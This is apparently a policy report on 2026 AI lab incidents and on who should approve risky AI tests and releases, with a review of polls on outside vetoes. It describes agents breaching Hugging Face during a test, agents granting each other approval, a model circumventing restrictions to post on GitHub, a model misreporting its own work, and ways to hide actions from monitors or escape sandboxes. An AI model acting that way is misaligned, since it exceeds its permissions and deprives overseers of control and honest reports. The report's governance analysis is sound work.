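Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of software. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attacker had taken any of OpenAI's data. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that the attack had probably come from its own test.

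The on-call staff in June saw that the agents were using the service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network, but still advised letting the test run. That looks more like an error of judgment than a lack of information. The restart on 7 July is also hard to defend. OpenAI had repaired the flaw it knew about, but nobody had established what else the agents could do, and the leaders handling the incident did not know about the messages. Requiring the same approvals for a restart as for a release would have involved more people, but would have helped only if somebody who knew about the messages had told them.

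OpenAI has since given staff less discretion over whether to stop a test. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a rule under which staff are expected to pause an activity after an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The June alert was genuine, so they would probably have had to pause the test under this rule. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers, which is modest for a test that isn't urgent.

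Staff can halt only the copies of a model that they can find. OpenAI reported that by 23 July it had shut down all work involving the prototype's family of models, but on 29 July it found another version and shut that down too.

Meanwhile, the agents had begun giving each other permission. When one hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A developer that lets agents work in groups should ensure that the agents can recognise human approval and cannot issue it themselves.

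### When an outsider runs the test

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during cyber tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the models were intentionally run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a third party's test environment was misconfigured. Anthropic reviewed the incidents with Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks.

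Two of the three organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third organisation. None of the three could refuse or stop the test. Anthropic and the third party could, but they did not know they needed to because they thought the model was in a sealed environment.

In a separate case, a government body, the UK's AI Security Institute, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access with its cyber safeguards off, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that the institute found no resulting real-world harm. The institute had no product to sell, so removing the profit motive does not by itself make a test safe. If a public body approves dangerous tests, someone else should also check the ones it runs itself.

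Nobody could ask every owner of a computer on the internet for consent. An approver could instead distinguish tests by whether they have internet access. A test in a sealed environment would need evidence that the seal holds. A test with internet access puts strangers at risk in much the same way as a release, so it should need at least the same approvals.

#### Ordinary work inside the company

Employees also use unreleased models for ordinary research, where the boundary is less obvious. IT Brief New Zealand describes an OpenAI model that was working to improve a standard AI training benchmark. The company had told it to report its results only on Slack, the internal chat service. The model instead followed the benchmark's public instructions, spent about an hour finding a way around the restrictions, and posted its work on GitHub, a public code-sharing site.

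That did little harm, but the same persistence in a model with access to customer data could do much more. Before redeploying the model internally, OpenAI replayed some earlier cases of misbehaviour with new monitoring. The monitoring caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI, which designed and assessed the test itself, judged the missed ones low in severity. The company's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to internal use only "in some cases", where a model might get around human oversight (OpenAI).

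### Who stopped, and who started again

OpenAI and Anthropic halted several activities after these incidents. In each case the company itself decided to stop.

| Halt | Trigger | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses some training of models meant for release, August | The Hugging Face attack, and early signs that Astra might have critical cyber capabilities | This training stopped for two weeks; on 18 August the largest planned run was still on hold |
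| Anthropic suspends outside cyber tests of unreleased models and some higher-risk training | The three breaches | Both lasted several weeks; outside tests and most training had resumed by 31 August |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in internal safety tests | OpenAI was still holding the model back on 18 November |

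OpenAI's September pause in training lasted 11 days, and the company announced its end on 23 October, three weeks after training had restarted. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. They found several ways out, which the company closed. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes a statement in which OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. The statement does not rule out a route that is harder to exploit. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access, which is a stronger precaution than relying on the test result alone.

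Unlike a pause in training, Anthropic's suspension of outside tests cut off some of the best independent evidence about its models while it lasted. The suspension was reasonable because the test environment was the problem, but a developer that suspends outside tests should also hold back the models those tests would have covered. OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* reports that some high-risk training environments stayed paused until people had reviewed them or engineers had updated the monitoring.

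GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the models in the September pause. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, telling the *Wall Street Journal* that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had or hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI hopes to train future models from the same base.

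This was a discretionary release, and OpenAI's internal process stopped it without outside help, which is real evidence that a developer can refuse to release its own product. But Sam Altman put the decision down to the "normal course" of business, since users would not have liked the model. The case is therefore weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do with a dangerous model that customers loved.

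A pause hurts the company that takes it. OpenAI says that its pause weakened its competitive position and that it didn't know whether other developers were applying comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training for new models by six weeks, though it said the delay was unrelated to the incidents. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, called the August pause a good sign. She thinks developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards instead of observing a fixed delay, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. But the company losing money each day also decides when enough time has passed. An outsider's consent would therefore be more useful for restarting than for stopping, since these companies have shown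 they can stop quickly once they understand the problem.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 12 September Altman promised that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. OpenAI had already let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine internal records of the Hugging Face attack.

Such access later allowed METR and Redwood to find several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. They reported their findings on 22 October, when training had been running for three weeks. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

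Embedded evaluators can therefore find faults, and publish them if their agreement allows, but they cannot stop the company from carrying on. Letting them check the repairs before a restart would be a small step. They would only need to judge whether the company had fixed what it said it had fixed, not whether the whole training programme was wise.

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, was the main technical contact for METR. He wrote that managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job" (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI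 says the three broke clear rules on handling sensitive information and that it remains committed to outside evaluators. The researchers deny leaking anything.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers' former colleagues may now be more careful about what they tell METR. Such caution would affect evaluators less if they could read the logs directly and if the agreement listed what staff may tell them.

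### A safety case before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further. It says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, continues. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

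As 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the guidelines, approval would work like this:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in it, and the training team must reply.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each has a veto.
4. The board's Safety and Security Committee can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them.
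5. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, and a new flaw that undermines the case triggers a plan to pause every affected run.

Giving each of three leaders a veto suits a training run, which is nearly always discretionary, but the vetoes are not independent if all three leaders rely on the training team's document. The dissenting report is a good remedy if its author has time to run separate tests. OpenAI would also hold the senior leader in charge of the run responsible for the safety case and the response to any incident.

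Only employees have a veto. Auditors may check the argument, but the guidelines give them no power to reject it, so outsiders can again only offer an opinion. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and exclude internal and external deployment. The guidelines might have caught the behaviours the prototype learned in training, but the July attack happened during a test.

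OpenAI partly closed that gap in November. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, and the board committee may oversee them. If these checks were mandatory for the most capable models, someone outside the research teams would have to review each model before employees started using it.

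### What a company's incident report can establish

The main evidence here is the companies' own reports. They are most convincing when they embarrass the company, as when OpenAI disclosed that its staff had seen the June activity and let the test run. The reports about July also have some independent support, because Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen passwords that OpenAI later found among the agents' files, and both companies had traced the same outside account.

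The reports give much less detail about who authorised decisions. OpenAI limited its technical report to technical lessons and said it was still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. The reports show which servers the agents entered, and on which day, but not who approved the restart on 7 July or what that person knew.

They also leave outsiders unable to check the harm. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the models had hacked Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI described the use of four accounts on outside services, which sounds milder, and withheld one organisation's name. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* records that the companies revised their accounts of the incident after publication, and argues that this is acceptable if each correction is dated. That is right, because without dates nobody could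 tell what a company knew when it decided to resume.

A company can report only the incidents it notices. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe. OpenAI searched its records for incidents it had missed, and has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Without helping attackers, a regulator could require every report to state who approved the test, who had the power to stop it, and when the company told each affected outsider.

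## What experts and the public say about who should decide

In tests, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the systems of organisations that had no say over the testing. Most American respondents to more general polls about who should control powerful AI want somebody outside the companies to check it. It is less clear whether they would let that outsider block a launch, or would want the same rule for a defensive release.

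### What specialists agreed on in 2023

Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 specialists to rate 50 statements about what companies trying to build AGI should do (*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, 2023). Fifty-one replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023, and about half of them worked at such companies. Some statements were optional, so fewer people rated them.

| What a company should do | Somewhat or strongly agreed | People who answered |
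|---|---|---|
| Assess a powerful model's risks before deploying it | 98% | 51 |
| Commission an outside audit of the model before deploying it | 98% | 51 |
| Have at least two people make critical decisions about development and deployment | 84% | 38 |
| Have a board committee that oversees risk management | 81% | 37 |
| Treat internal deployments much like external ones | 78% | 36 |
| Notify an appropriate government body before deployment | 73% | 51 |
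| Notify those the model will affect negatively before deployment | 56% | 36 |

None of the 50 statements would give anyone outside the company a veto. The two-person rule comes closest to an approval requirement, but two executives who want the launch would satisfy it.

Almost everyone surveyed agreed that companies should prepare and practise an emergency plan, which might include switching systems off. But the survey included no statement about faster approval for urgently needed releases.

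Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the abstract wording of their survey probably raised agreement. Two people can favour an outside audit but disagree about who should pay for it and what should happen if the model fails. The sample also leaned towards people who had worked on AGI safety, who may worry about the risks more than other specialists. The replies are now mainly of historical interest because they predate the first frontier safety framework and all the restricted releases of 2026.

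More recently, in July 2026, expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades are a reason for caution about leaving approval to developers, because a rule that let developers decide would apply to the least careful companies as well as the most careful. The grades don't show who the reviewers think should approve a release.

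### A poll taken during the Fable 5 suspension

On 18 and 19 June 2026, while the government's suspension of Fable 5 was still in force, a polling company questioned 1,690 US adults. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which has a margin of error of 2.8 percentage points, asked whether they supported or opposed several regulations:

- 89% supported requiring companies to have independent evaluators review their most powerful systems before deployment.
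- 81% supported giving the federal government authority to block a system's release "if it is found to pose a risk".

According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 83% of Democrats and 80% of Republicans supported the second proposal.

When asked separately who should generally have the final say in safety disputes between the government and AI companies, 49% of respondents chose the government, 15% chose the companies and 35% were unsure. Much of the drop from 81% probably comes from the "not sure" option, which the question about blocking releases didn't offer. Among those who picked a side, 77% picked the government.

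Both questions left out details that matter to an approver. The first didn't specify who must find the risk or how serious it must be, and almost any frontier model poses some risk. The second didn't specify which side wanted to go ahead. In February the Pentagon demanded uses that Anthropic considered unsafe, and in June the government stopped a model that Anthropic considered safe. A respondent could reasonably want the government to win the June dispute but lose the February one. A veto only lets the government stop a deployment, whereas a general "final say" might also let it insist on one.

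The AI Policy Institute, a think tank, had polled 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June, just before the suspension. In its *AI Toplines* (2026), 65% preferred a rule requiring companies to submit their most advanced models for government safety review before public release, while 22% preferred to let companies choose whether to have their models tested. The two polls asked different questions, so comparing them can't show whether the suspension changed anyone's mind.

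Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) described the institute as favouring a cautious approach to AI deployment, and the institute's respondents came from online panels that people choose to join. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, got a similar result when it polled Republican voters in May 2026. The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) reported that 71% preferred mandatory testing and 17% preferred voluntary testing. Given Verasight's results, the support is unlikely to come merely from how advocates word their questions, though the exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction.

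### Does support for testing mean support for a veto?

If a rule requires a test but doesn't specify what happens when a model fails, the developer still decides whether to deploy it. Poll questions differ widely on this point.

Two organisations have polled people about something close to authorisation. In January 2025 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,228 people to choose among regulatory approaches, as Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reported. One approach combined safety standards with approval from a government board before deployment. The University of Maryland asked whether AI programs that make decisions should have to pass a government test before anyone uses them.

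| Poll | What the question proposed | Support | What happens if the reviewer objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight, June 2026 | Independent review before deployment | 89% | Not stated |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Required government review before public release | 65% | Not stated |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Federal authority to block a risky system | 81% | The government can stop the release |
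| University of Maryland | A government test that the program must pass before use | 79% | Nobody may use the program |
| Transformer, January 2025 | Safety standards and a government board's approval | 73% | The company may not deploy |

These percentages can't be ranked against each other, because the polls offered different alternatives and sampled different people. But Verasight asked the same respondents about both of its proposals. If 89% supported independent review and 81% supported a government power to block releases, at least 70% must have supported both. Most respondents who supported review therefore also supported the power to block.

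A power to block is weaker than a requirement for consent, because the company may launch if officials say nothing. The January 2025 question proposed consent but bundled it with safety standards, so some of the 73% may have wanted only the standards. The Maryland test would check for illegal or biased decisions and for security flaws in the program. Someone could want such a test for software that sorts benefit claims without having a view on a model that finds flaws in other people's software.

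The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, reported that 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies. This is further evidence that people don't want companies to set their own rules, but such standards don't necessarily give anyone the power to refuse a particular launch.

### Companies, officials or independent experts

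People trust AI companies least. According to the Futurum Group's *Americans Want AI to Cure Cancer*, Anthropic surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans and found that only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about developing and using AI. Anthropic had little reason to exaggerate this distrust. In the Verasight poll, 43% thought companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and only 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public.

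More people trust the government than Anthropic when asked to compare them directly, though many people have no opinion. When Verasight asked whom respondents trusted more to judge whether "the model" was safe, 30% chose the US government, 14% chose Anthropic and 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Only about half had heard of Claude.

Confidence in the government is also low when people aren't comparing it with companies. In a May poll of 2,064 adults, two-thirds thought government policy certainly or probably wouldn't ensure that AI is used appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). An Associated Press-NORC poll in October found that 67% disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few respondents thought either party had an advantage on the issue (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is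 developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

People can consistently distrust the government and still want it to have a veto. A veto gives a second party a chance to catch the developer's mistake, and it doesn't let officials launch anything themselves. Distrust is a stronger objection to letting officials choose a model's customers, as they did with GPT-5.6. Verasight didn't ask about that power, so its 81% result isn't evidence of public support for it.

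In a 2025 Gallup poll, 72% of respondents wanted independent experts to conduct safety tests before release. Asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together, and 16% would let each company write its own. These figures add up to more than 100%, so many people evidently wanted more than one rule-maker. In a September 2026 poll of 2,051 adults, described in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), people likewise wanted companies and the government to share responsibility.

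Sharing responsibility could mean that the government and the companies must both consent, or that the government writes rules and the companies apply them. People who want experts to run the tests may not want them to make the final decision.

People are less sure which part of government should act. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) reports a February–March poll of 1,330 people in which 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% preferred the states and 33% were unsure. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that also found little agreement on who should regulate AI.

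These polls are all American, so even strong support for a federal veto would not amount to consent from everyone at risk. An older KPMG study, which Axios cited in 2023, put confidence that governments could regulate AI at 45% in the United Kingdom, 49% in the United States and 86% in China.

### Would people make defenders wait?

Pollsters who mention a drawback of review usually cite slower innovation. The AI Policy Institute told respondents that a formal review process could create red tape, slow innovation and give officials too much control, and 65% still supported the process, while 19% opposed it. The institute mentioned no drawbacks when it asked about required and voluntary review, the question that produced the widely quoted 65% to 22% result.

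Majorities in other polls also favoured care over speed in AI development. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% of respondents said companies should get AI right even if progress was slower, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). In the Fox News poll that Balara described, eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid advances meant to keep the country ahead of rivals such as China.

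These questions cover the drawbacks of delaying a discretionary launch, but not the harm of making defenders wait during an attack. The University of Maryland came closer when it gave respondents the argument that "the private sector can move faster than the government to address risks". But this was an argument against regulation in general, and respondents found the arguments for regulation more convincing.

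Neither Verasight nor the AI Policy Institute asked separately about releases limited to defenders or told respondents how long a review would take. Their results are therefore reasonable evidence of support for checking ordinary commercial releases, but weak evidence about urgent defensive ones. Someone who told a pollster that powerful models need review might accept making fifty maintainers wait a week but object to three months.

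The alternatives offered can also change the result a great deal. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 63% preferred a temporary ban on more powerful AI systems to no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safeguards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the safeguards. Similarly, a three-month review could look more popular when the only alternative is no review than when a one-week review is also offered.

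A pollster could test this with a method Verasight has used. Verasight asked people about a proposal to transfer AI companies' stock to a public fund, telling half of them that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders and the other half that it came from an unnamed senator. Support was 64% when Sanders was named and 69% when he wasn't. Among Republicans, it was 48% when he was named and 59% when he wasn't.

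In a survey on AI approval, half the respondents could read that a company wants to sell a new model to the public, and the other half that it wants to give the same model to engineers who repair hospital software during an attack. Within each half, some would read that government review takes a week and others that it takes three months. A sample the size of Verasight's would provide about 420 respondents for each of the four versions, enough to detect a large effect of purpose or delay but not a small one.

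Even a well-designed poll would show only whom people want to decide, not how well those chosen would do it. An exercise could test how well they decide. The organisers would simulate an attack, give players incomplete test results and a deadline, and ask them to release or withhold a system. Some players would act as developers who profit from a launch, and others as officials or hospital representatives. The organisers would know which systems were dangerous, so they could count how often each group released a dangerous one or withheld a safe one.

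Sah and Stiglitz's formulas require those error rates as inputs. The rates would be rough, because players who risk nothing might be more reckless than real officials. They would still be a better starting point than the illustrative 90% and 20% used earlier to compare approval rules.
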